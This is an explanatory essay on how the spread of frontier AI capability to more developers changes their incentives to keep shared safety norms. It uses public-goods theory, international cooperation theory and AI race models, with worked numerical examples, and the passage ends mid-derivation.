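# How the spread of frontier AI capability affects compliance with shared safety norms

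## What spreads, what counts as defection, and who bears the cost

A safety norm in artificial intelligence (AI) is a practice that developers expect of one another, whether or not law requires it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. These norms matter most for frontier developers, the organisations able to build AI models at or near the best current capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not suffice unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Those incentives depend partly on how many developers there are. An increase from three firms to twenty, for example, could make a breach more or less damaging, both to the developer that commits it and to everyone else.

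### Kinds of wider access

Diffusion is growth in the number of actors that can build or freely run models near the frontier. It happens most directly when more firms train their own frontier models. Each new firm makes its own decisions about testing and release, so it can break any norm that existing developers can break.

Capability also spreads when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. How much capability each release spreads depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which can be measured.

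With paid access, by contrast, the customer sends requests to a model that stays on servers the developer controls, and the developer can refuse a request, keep records or close the account. New subscribers may do a great deal with the model, but they do not increase the number of actors able to remove its safeguards. Paid access therefore spreads the use of a capability but is not diffusion in the sense above.

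### Norms, regimes and defection

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) supplied the standard vocabulary for shared restraint among states. It defines a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures for reaching joint decisions, stated or unstated, that gives the actors in a field similar expectations of how each will behave. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations, while rules prescribe or forbid particular acts. In AI, the belief that a capable enough model could help someone build a weapon is a principle; the expectation that developers test for that ability is a norm; a specified test at a specified threshold is a rule. Much current practice of this kind is set out in developers' own safety policies, which *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*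 (Mengesha, 2026) describes as concentrating on capability evaluations, conditions for deployment and limits on use.

Defection means breaking a shared norm while others keep it, openly or in secret. Which of the two it is affects what happens to the norm afterwards, as Krasner illustrated with the protection of diplomats. Spies who work under diplomatic cover weaken that regime because practice drifts away from the norm, but by acting in secret they avoid challenging the norm itself. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the regime as such. A developer that quietly skips a test is acting like the spies. An outsider, meaning a state or developer that has the capability but has never accepted the norm, may do the same harm, but it breaks no commitment, and the others may have no penalty ready for it.

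*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines cooperation and defection among companies by their investment in responsible development. A company cooperates if it keeps that investment at an acceptable level and defects if it falls below that level. Cooperating companies can still compete over everything else. The paper acknowledges that this definition is a simplification, since investment comes in degrees, agreements can be vague, and a company may defect unintentionally because it failed to foresee the effects of underinvesting.

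### When a breach pays

A developer that follows only its own interest will defect when

gain > (chance of detection × penalty) + own share of the harm.

The gain might be an earlier release or money saved on testing. Everything to the right of the inequality sign is the private cost of defecting. The inequality does not include harm to others, which is the damage or added risk that falls on everyone except the defector.

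Suppose a developer's breach would do 100 units of harm, 1 of which would fall on the developer itself. Other developers and regulators have a 10% chance of detecting the breach and would impose a penalty of 20 units. The developer's expected loss is 3 units, 2 from the penalty and 1 from the harm. If it stands to gain 4, it goes ahead, and everyone else loses 99. If the chance of detection were 20%, its expected loss would be 5 and it would comply.

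Economists know this gap from public goods, which are open to everyone and which one person can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit, so markets may provide too little safety and each actor is tempted to rely on the efforts of others. The paper also notes an exception, the "privileged group" of actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. In the inequality, such an actor's own share of the harm is so large that it would comply without a penalty, an incentive that a newcomer with little to lose doesn't have.

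In principle, a fine can close the gap. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, shows that when a computer system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the right fine equals the cost that a failure imposes on the others, and it should fall on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. In the illustration that cost is 99, so with a 10% chance of detection the fine would have to be 990 for the expected fine to equal 99. Companies may not be able to pay such fines. Askell and colleagues observe that if a firm's losses from a catastrophe are capped at what it can pay, it will probably give the worst outcomes too little weight.

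Diffusion can change every factor in a developer's decision to defect. Close rivals can increase the gain from a shortcut, an effect studied in formal models of AI races. A larger field is harder to monitor, though it also includes more people with the skill to notice a breach. Penalties are weaker when a developer shut out by one partner can turn to another, but newcomers can strengthen them by helping to impose them. If newcomers are smaller and have less exposed to the damage, they also bear a smaller share of the harm from their own defection.

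What a developer expects of its rivals matters too. Askell and colleagues write the choice as a game between two companies. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating pays if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff from cooperating alone, c the payoff from defecting alone and d the payoff when both defect. Two companies can each prefer a to d and still both end up at d, if neither has enough confidence in the other.

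The assumption of self-interest is a simplification. Krasner argues that behaviour under a regime includes some sense of general obligation and cannot rest on short-term calculation alone. Askell and colleagues do not believe that companies care only about profit either. They assume this as a kind of worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The inequality is best read as a measure of the pressure on a norm, and some developers will withstand more pressure than others.

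### Weakest-link and additive goods

How much one breach matters depends on how individual contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared the usual assumption, that a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, with alternatives. Under his weakest-link rule, the amount available to all equals the smallest contribution. Varian illustrates the difference with a city wall, whose strength may depend on the builders' total work or on the height of its lowest point.

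Keeping a dangerous capability out of general circulation is a weakest-link good. If five developers have models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and one of them publishes its weights, the restraint of the other four no longer keeps the capability from anyone. Screening customers for fraud is closer to an additive good, which depends on the sum of all contributions. If one developer stops screening, more scams are run on its model, but the other developers' screening still prevents some fraud elsewhere. Screening also has a weakest-link element, because fraudsters can move to the laxest service. Varian likewise expected many systems to combine the types.

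Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in voluntary provision is milder for weakest-link goods than for additive goods, because nobody can rely on others' efforts when each contribution is indispensable. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly supported it.

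In Varian's model, adding actors to a weakest-link system changes nothing if they all have the same costs and benefits, and the best outcome that self-interest can sustain is also the best for the group. If their costs differ, the actor with the highest cost of effort sets the level for everyone. Each new actor may have a higher cost than any before, so reliability falls as the group grows. In an additive system, reliability rises with size because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can contribute at low cost. The model fits AI imperfectly, since a new frontier developer is a new source of risk as well as a possible contributor. But it does give a reason to check, as capability spreads, how far the newcomers differ from the existing developers.

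### An illustration with 3, 10 and 20 developers

If each of N developers independently has a 5% chance of breaking a weakest-link norm, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^N. If the first breach does 100 units of harm and later ones add none, the expected harm is 100 times that chance. A given developer's breach adds an expected 100 × 0.95^(N − 1) units of harm, because it matters only if none of the other N − 1 developers has already broken the norm. The last column of the table shows the additive case, in which every breach does 100 units of harm.

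| Developers (illustration) | Expected harm, only the first breach counts | Expected harm added by one breach | Expected harm, every breach counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3 | 90 | 15 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 63 | 50 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 38 | 100 |

In the weakest-link case, total harm more than quadruples as the number of developers rises from 3 to 20, while the harm added by any further defection falls by more than half. A developer in the larger group has some grounds for saying that its restraint achieves less, since someone else has probably already broken the norm. It also expects to suffer less from its own defection. If it bears 1% of the harm, its expected share drops from 0.90 units to 0.38, so a gain of 0.5 with no expected penalty would tempt it in a group of 20 but not in a group of 3. The fixed 5% chance of defection is therefore optimistic for large groups of self-interested developers.

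That excuse does not hold when harm is additive. Each breach adds 100 units of harm, no matter how many came before it, so the harm a defector causes does not shrink as the field grows.

### The unilateralist's curse

The formula for at least one breach also appears in a well-known argument about well-meaning actors. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a hazardous scientific result. All members want the common good, but each estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, the member who overestimates it most in effect decides for the group, and the largest overestimate tends to be bigger in a larger group. In their example, the true value is −1 and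 the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly takes the step about 16% of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

None of this depends on greed, so penalties aimed at the gain from defecting may miss a developer that sincerely believes its release is harmless. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, for instance by sharing its reasoning with the others, demanding stronger evidence as the group grows, or deferring to a majority vote. They extend the argument to "spoilers", cases where any one member can block something that requires everyone's agreement, as when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it.

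Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who acted against the prevailing view, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if the decision had been put to a vote among those with access to them. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own objection by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that a bias towards it did some good. The dispute matters for AI norms because a norm can be mistaken. The 100 units of harm in the illustration are an assumption, and breaching a badly designed rule might do no harm.

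### Why independence is a strong assumption

Both calculations assume that each actor decides independently. But frontier developers use similar methods and read the same research, so they may well make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all actors breach together or not at all, the chance of a breach stays at 5% however many actors there are, and expected weakest-link harm stays at 5 units instead of rising to 64.2. Expected additive harm is unchanged, but any harm comes from all the actors at once.

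One breach can also cause others. Askell and colleagues describe trust as prone to vicious cycles, in which a company that visibly loses confidence in a rival gives the rival reason to respond in kind. Some safety policies include a version of this response. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, a frontier developer, allows itself to lower a required safeguard if another actor passes a capability threshold without that safeguard, and classes the provision as a relaxation of commitments. Such contagion makes no difference to a weakest-link good, which the first breach has already destroyed, but it can greatly increase the loss of an additive one. If any breach among 20 developers led all the others to follow, there would be a 64.2% chance of 2,000 units of harm. The expected loss would be about 1,280 units, compared with 100 if the developers decided independently.

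## What theories of international cooperation predict when the number of powers grows

The 5% chance of defection in the illustrations above was an assumption. Theories of international cooperation offer explanations for what raises or lowers that chance when no authority governs the parties, and in many of them the number of parties is an important cause. The theories are mostly about states, but much of the reasoning also applies to firms.

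### Why larger groups may cooperate less

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a shared good because of free riding, or relying on the efforts of others. Oliver and Marwell, in *Paradox of Group Size*, set out the three sizes of group in his theory. The smallest is the privileged group, which Blomquist and colleagues treat as an exception to free riding. In a moderate group, nobody can supply much of the good alone, but some members can make a difference that the others notice. In a large group, no single contribution is noticeable. Group size in this theory therefore depends on members' influence as well as their number. Twenty AI developers would still be a moderate group if the others could tell when one stopped testing its models.

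Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that governments need more time and information to recognise a common interest and negotiate terms when there are more of them. Two governments did this with great difficulty in the Cuban missile crisis, and the task was far harder for the larger number involved in 1914. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell cooperation from defection, or is too weak at home to respond to a breach.

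With more powers, it also becomes harder to punish only the one that broke the rules. Oye explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody confessed than if everyone did. When two prisoners face this choice repeatedly, either can retaliate against a confession by confessing the next time, which harms only the prisoner who confessed first. Among 20 prisoners, where one confession could convict everyone, retaliating also harms the 18 who kept silent. They may then retaliate too, causing cooperation to collapse.

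A regime can ease these difficulties by defining what counts as a breach and organising penalties that fall only on the violator. Oye's example is CoCom, a committee through which Japan and members of NATO limited militarily useful exports to the Soviet Union. Because its members had agreed on a list of banned goods, none needed to retaliate over exports that were not on it.

Governments can also make the group smaller. A state can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to others, although the gains will be smaller and the outsiders may try to undermine the arrangement. Oye points out that shrinking the group does not work for an embargo, since the target needs only one willing supplier. An embargo is a weakest-link good, so an agreement that leaves out a capable supplier achieves little.

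### Single leaders and small groups

Hegemonic stability theory also suggests that cooperation becomes harder as power spreads. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that regimes develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state, the hegemon. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version, in which the hegemon gains enough from the shared good to supply it alone, from a coercive version, in which it makes others contribute. The spread of power threatens both arrangements, because the leading state has less reason to supply the good alone and less ability to make others contribute.

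Snidal objected that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. If they can, a few of them may take over when the leader declines. Suppose a state gives up 3 units with each act of restraint, which produces 8 units of benefit, divided among states in proportion to their size. A hegemon that receives half of the benefit gets 4 units from its own restraint, so it gains even if it acts alone. If the largest states receive a quarter each, one acting alone gets only 2 and loses overall, but two acting together get 4 each. If they receive an eighth each, four must act together to gain. A coalition gains when its members together receive more than three-eighths of the benefit. As power spreads, more states have to agree, but they can still gain by doing so.

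In *After Hegemony*, Keohane likewise argues that regimes can arise without a hegemon if shared interests are strong enough and other conditions are favourable. He adds that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. States may therefore keep up a norm they agreed on when power was concentrated, even if they could no longer negotiate it from scratch. This is a reason to settle safety norms while frontier developers are few.

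A small group doesn't automatically act like a single leader, however. According to *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, great powers can act as a "group hegemon" only if they have an institution that shapes their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that the group's own members are also tempted to free ride, and that they cannot punish outsiders by withholding the good without harming themselves. This is less of a problem when the group can exclude others from the benefit. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, notes that critics of hegemonic stability theory have questioned whether free trade, the theory's standard example, is a public good.

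### A repeated game in which numbers help

Olson's argument concerns a single decision to contribute, but developers and states interact repeatedly. The following game illustrates how repetition changes the effect of the number of participants.

In every round, each of n actors decides whether to keep a norm. Keeping it lowers the actor's own payoff by c and raises every actor's payoff, including its own, by b. The loss is greater than the actor's own gain but smaller than the group's total gain, so b < c < nb. Everyone sees any breach, and after the first one all actors abandon the norm permanently. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much an actor values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is low for an actor that is impatient or doubts it will survive to the next round.

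If everyone keeps the norm, each actor receives nb − c in every round, which is worth (nb − c)/(1 − δ) in total. An actor that breaks the norm saves the cost and still enjoys the benefit of the others' restraint, (n − 1)b, but it receives nothing after that round. Keeping the norm therefore pays if

(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

With c = 3 and b = 2, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 for two actors, 0.25 for three and 0.1 for six. Contrary to Olson's prediction, a larger group can sustain cooperation among less patient actors. A breach gains the defector 1 unit, c − b, whatever the group's size, but in a larger group the defector loses the restraint of more partners.

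The effect reverses if the actors have to divide a fixed benefit among themselves. Let each act of restraint produce a total benefit of B, so that each actor receives B/n. Putting B/n in place of b gives

δ ≥ (nc − B)/((n − 1)B).

With c = 3 and B = 4, the minimum is 0.5 for two actors, 0.625 for three and 0.7 for six, and it approaches 0.75 as the group grows. This case is closer to Olson's reasoning, because each new member reduces what the others receive from a contribution.

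A benefit that does not shrink as more people share it has "jointness of supply", in Oliver and Marwell's term. A lower risk of an AI-assisted epidemic is a joint benefit. Extra sales that developers win through a shared reputation for safety are closer to a fixed benefit, because each additional developer competes for them. A single norm can produce both kinds of benefit, in which case an increase in the number of developers will strengthen one incentive to comply and weaken another.

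### When breaches go undetected

The assumption that everyone sees a breach is the easiest to doubt. Suppose that the others detect a breach with probability q in each round, and respond only if they detect it. An actor then has to weigh the saving of c − b against a probability q of losing all future cooperation, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (c − b)/((c − b) + q(nb − c)).

The table applies this formula to the same numbers, with B/n in place of b where the actors divide the benefit.

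| Actors | Each receives b = 2, detection certain | Each receives b = 2, detection 50% | Actors divide B = 4, detection certain | Actors divide B = 4, detection 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Poorer detection means actors need more patience in every case. If detection also gets worse as the group grows, as Oye's argument suggests, a larger group can lose its advantage. When each actor receives b = 2 and the chance of detection falls to one in nine, six actors need as much patience as two actors need when detection is certain. If the chance falls to 5%, the six need a discount factor of about 0.69.

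Mistaken accusations also become more frequent as the number of actors grows. If each actor has a 1% chance in every round of wrongly appearing to have broken the norm, two actors can expect their first false alarm after about 50 rounds, six actors after about 17, and 20 actors after five or six. If punishment is permanent, one false alarm ends cooperation for good. Shorter punishments would let a group recover from its mistakes but would deter less.

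### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) centers on another weakness of permanent punishment. When everyone abandons the norm, those who kept it suffer along with the defector. They would all do better to forgive the breach and start again, and governments can meet and agree to do so. The threat therefore does little to deter a defector that expects forgiveness. For this reason, Barrett considers only punishments that the punishers, as a group, would not prefer to call off.

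One candidate is a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which an actor keeps the norm unless it has broken it less often than any of the others. After a single breach, the culprit returns to compliance for one round while the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. In the round of punishment each punisher receives b from the culprit's compliance and pays nothing. If the punishers forgave the culprit at once, each would receive nb − c. They have no reason to forgive as long as b ≥ nb − c, or

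n ≤ (b + c)/b.

With b = 2 and c = 3, the limit is 2.5, so only two actors can sustain full cooperation. In a pair, the injured actor gets 2 by punishing and 1 by forgiving, but in a group of six, each injured actor would still get 2 by punishing and would get 9 by forgiving. If the threat of permanent punishment were believable, the same six actors would need very little patience to cooperate. Barrett shows that no other strategy can raise the limit, even when actors are extremely patient.

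His limit also reverses the effect of dividing the benefit. If the actors share B = 4, as many as four can sustain cooperation, because a return to cooperation is worth only 1 to each of them and they lose little by delaying it. This fits Barrett's general finding that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. In one of his examples, each country gives up 149 units to cooperate and gains 1 unit for each country that cooperates. As many as 150 countries can sustain this agreement, but each ends up only 1 unit better off than without cooperation.

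Barrett's model assumes identical countries, and its limit applies to full cooperation, so it doesn't rule out a useful agreement among some of the countries. The limit also assumes that countries punish a defector by abandoning the norm themselves. If they can impose a penalty that hurts the defector but does little harm to the punishers, such as cutting off trade, the threat need not become less believable as the group grows.

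Barrett also warns against applying the theory to firms without checking whether their cooperation is legal. Firms that can lawfully cooperate can sign a contract and have a court enforce it, whereas firms whose cooperation is illegal may be unable to negotiate openly. AI developers in one country could therefore have an enforcer that states lack, unless competition law prevents the agreement.

### High compliance and shallow agreements

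States mostly obey real treaties without being threatened, which may seem hard to reconcile with the emphasis on punishment above. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally tend to comply with the treaties they join, and that many failures result from unclear terms or a lack of capacity. It also argues that a regime needs an acceptable level of compliance, which may fall short of strict compliance. If this is right, newcomers will often need clearer rules and practical help more than threats.

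Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accept that states comply with their treaties but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States often comply because the treaties they write require little more than they would have done anyway. For example, if every party already planned to cut its arsenal by 2%, a treaty requiring a 2% cut will achieve perfect compliance and change nothing. Under deeper cooperation, states must give up more, so they are more tempted to cheat and stronger enforcement is needed. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a norm is strong unless one also knows how its parties would have behaved without it.

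Barrett adds to the dispute by separating compliance from participation. International law expects a state to keep the treaties it has joined, but no norm obliges it to join any. He therefore accepts Chayes and Chayes's premise, assumes that every signatory keeps its word, and asks how many countries would sign. In one example with five countries, each country that cooperates bears a cost of 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. Two countries sign and cooperate, for a net gain of 2 each, while the three outsiders gain 6 each. A third country would get 5 by signing, so it prefers to stay out and get 6.

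In this example, only two countries would sign even if there were 20, because two are enough to make cooperation worthwhile and no other country gains by joining. Any additional countries would stay outside the agreement. Similarly, as AI capability spreads, existing developers could continue to keep all their commitments while the norm covers a shrinking share of developers.

### Relative gains

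So far, this section has assumed that each actor cares only about its own payoff. Realist scholars of international relations argue that states also worry about relative gains, meaning that they mind gaining less than a rival even when both gain. This concern can hinder cooperation. Mosher (2003) recounts in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that Duncan Snidal answered the realists by arguing that this concern generally declines as the number of states increases.

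Suppose a deal gives one state 2 units and its partner 3. If they are the only states, the first falls 1 unit behind its rival. If there are two other states that gain nothing, the first state's three rivals gain 1 unit on average, so it gains 1 unit more than that average. It then has a reason to accept the deal even if it cares only about its relative position.

Mosher disputes Snidal's conclusion, which he believes rests on two inaccurate assumptions. One of his objections is that Snidal measures relative gains in absolute amounts. A lead of 1 unit equals 1% of the resources of a state that has 100 units, but 5% for a state that has 20. If diffusion divides power among more and smaller states, the same lead may worry them more.

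The illustration also gives every rival equal weight. If two leading powers mainly fear each other, the arrival of ten minor powers will do little to reduce that fear, and the same would be true of two leading AI developers.

### Security, inspection and secrecy

States find it harder to build regimes for security than for economic matters. Many security concerns are competitive by nature, governments struggle to judge how much security they have or need, and mistakes can be impossible to correct. A country that lowers its tariffs can raise them again if its partner doesn't reciprocate, but one that disarms while its rival secretly keeps its weapons may be unable to retaliate. The repeated game leaves out this danger because injured actors in it always survive to punish.

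Oye's survey includes examples from finance and security. Charles Lipson found that rescheduling a country's debts required hundreds of creditors to cooperate, and that private sanctions and institutions helped them. Robert Jervis studied the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers restrained their rivalry from 1815 to 1854. He concluded that such concerts seem to arise only after a war against a state that sought dominance. Attempts to repeat the arrangement failed after each world war. The comparison suggests that the subject of an agreement can matter more than the number of parties. Oye also cites Jervis's argument that the spread of offensive military technology can increase the rewards of defection, so diffusion can make cooperation harder even if the number of rival states stays the same.

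Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. If no level of access can confirm compliance without exposing too much, two states may fail to agree even though both would prefer to spend less on weapons. An AI developer would have a similar reason to refuse inspections if inspectors could not check its safety practices without learning how to copy its model.

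Better technology does not necessarily solve the problem, because tools that can make cheating easier to spot can also make espionage more effective. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, considers tools such as small satellites and AI, which can collect more information or process it more easily. A monitoring technology helps most when it reveals whether a state is complying and little else.

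Monitoring becomes more complicated as the number of states grows. If every state inspected every other, two states would need 2 inspections, six would need 30 and 20 would need 380, and each state would expose its secrets to more potential rivals. A common inspectorate would need only one inspection per state, but every state would have to trust it. International organisations differ greatly in how they obtain information, and Xinyuan Dai criticises scholars for paying little attention to the details. For example, the organisation that monitors the nuclear non-proliferation treaty carries out inspections, but most human rights bodies do not. The value of q in the repeated game therefore depends partly on how institutions are designed.

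### Who gains the capability

The theories so far treat a new power as one more actor of the same kind. In a talk that the Belfer Center published as *Future Power*, the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguishes power transition, a shift of power from some states to others, from power diffusion, a shift from states to non-state actors. His use of "diffusion" is narrower than its use for AI models, which includes spread to both new states and new firms.

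A transition may replace one leading state with another without increasing the number of powers, in which case hegemonic stability theory is more relevant. A shift towards non-state actors adds parties that cannot sign treaties and that foreign governments may be able to reach only through the state where they operate. In *Power Shifts*, Nye expects states to remain the dominant actors but to find international politics harder to control as more actors take part. He thinks this shift may matter as much as a transition between major states.

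Many actors that could obtain a new technology will not be able to use it well. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a military innovation takes both the money to buy or build it and the organisational capacity to change recruitment, training or operations. Poor states cannot adopt an expensive innovation and may look for allies instead. A cheap but disruptive innovation can favour small or new organisations over rich ones with established routines.

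Organisational capacity is hard to measure. In his study of the spread of suicide bombing, Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as an indicator of their flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better one. His two requirements, money and organisational capacity, can also fall at different rates. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, other actors no longer have to pay to train it, but a company that wants to build a reliable service on it still needs skilled staff and suitable hardware. Someone who wants to remove its safeguards and misuse it once may need much less of either.

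## What models and experiments on AI races find when developers are added

Unlike the repeated games above, models of AI races include a prize for finishing first. Each developer chooses between speed and safety, the winner gains more than the rest, and a disaster hurts everyone. An additional developer can raise the danger by putting pressure on its rivals or by being another possible source of disaster. The models differ in which of these effects they include.

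### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and success is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so it values that success as much as its own at e = 0 and no more than a disaster at e = 1.

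The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by dropping all precautions. Differences in capability usually outweigh that point when μ = 5, but often do not when μ = 1.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

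s = μ/(en)

when μ is below en, and complete safety otherwise. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

At any given safety level, a team gains as much from cutting corners when there are five teams as when there are two. But it expects to lose less by doing so, because a team with four rivals has only a 20% chance that its own carelessness will make any difference. It therefore has less reason to be careful.

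### When more teams lower the risk

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams then take full precautions and weak ones gamble. A team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

if x is below en − e + 1, and complete safety if it is not. Take e = 0.5 and μ = 5. The threshold for complete safety is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so a team with a capability of 2 takes full precautions against one rival but lowers its safety level to about 0.67 against four. Each team is under more pressure in the larger field, yet the overall risk of disaster falls from 3.0% to 1.3%.

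This happens because the most capable team always wins, and a larger field is likely to contain at least one very capable team. A disaster is possible only if every team falls below the threshold, which has a 9% chance (0.3²) with two teams and a 7.8% chance (0.6⁵) with five. In those cases, the best of five teams tends to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, so the average risk is one in six with five teams and one in three with two.

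The reversal occurs only when skill matters a great deal. With the same enmity but μ = 1, the risk rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five. The reversal also disappears if all capabilities are public, because the leading team then sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to shrink as teams are added. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two settings.

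| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | μ = 1, e = 1: five teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Frontier developers publish test scores for many of their models, so their situation is probably closer to the last row than to the middle one. In that row, adding teams always increases the danger. But a newcomer changes the result only if it is capable enough to become first or second. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so a new team is as likely to lead as any other. Developers that gain capability through diffusion often start well behind, and in this model a distant follower would put no pressure on the leader.

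The model also assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster, so an extra team affects the risk only by changing the other teams' incentives and which team wins. This assumption fits a race in which the first powerful AI decides the outcome, but not one in which several developers run dangerous models at the same time.

### A fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, precautions hurt a team only by setting it back in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that safety also takes resources. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely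 to lead to catastrophe if it arrives.

In their model, a firm can also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than a critical size. In larger markets, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

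Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of earning its builder 100 units and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200. A firm with no rivals would not build it, because the expected value is 60 − 80 = −20. Now suppose there are ten equally matched firms and one firm's withdrawal would hardly change the risk. A firm that withdraws still expects to lose 80. If it stays, it has a one in ten chance of winning, which is worth 6, so its expected loss falls to 74. Every firm would prefer that nobody raced, but none gains by being the only one to stop. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a firm may call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since rules that bind its rivals also relieve the pressure on it.

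Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. Below that size, the extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend part of them on safety, but above it they raise the risk. Supplying more chips to developers could therefore improve safety when there are only a few of them and increase the risk when there are many.

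The result about fragmentation assumes that newcomers divide the industry's existing resources. This is reasonable if firms must share a limited supply of chips. It fits less well if newcomers bring their own investors and data centres, because total resources then grow with the number of firms.

### How long a developer is willing to wait

Gan (2026) models this other case, in which each new developer brings its own computing power, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce the danger before AI becomes more powerful, but a developer that slows down may lose the market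 to a rival.

V is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Each of N developers discounts later income at a monthly rate r. Each keeps a business worth B if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner of the market also receives a prize Π. κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

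Suppose all the developers are level and one of them considers waiting another month. It produces only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N. Against this it must set two losses. Its income arrives a month later, which costs r as a fraction of its expected payoff. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying that fall by Π and dividing by the developer's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives the second loss as a fraction of its payoff. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

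V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)Π/(N(Π + NB)).

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

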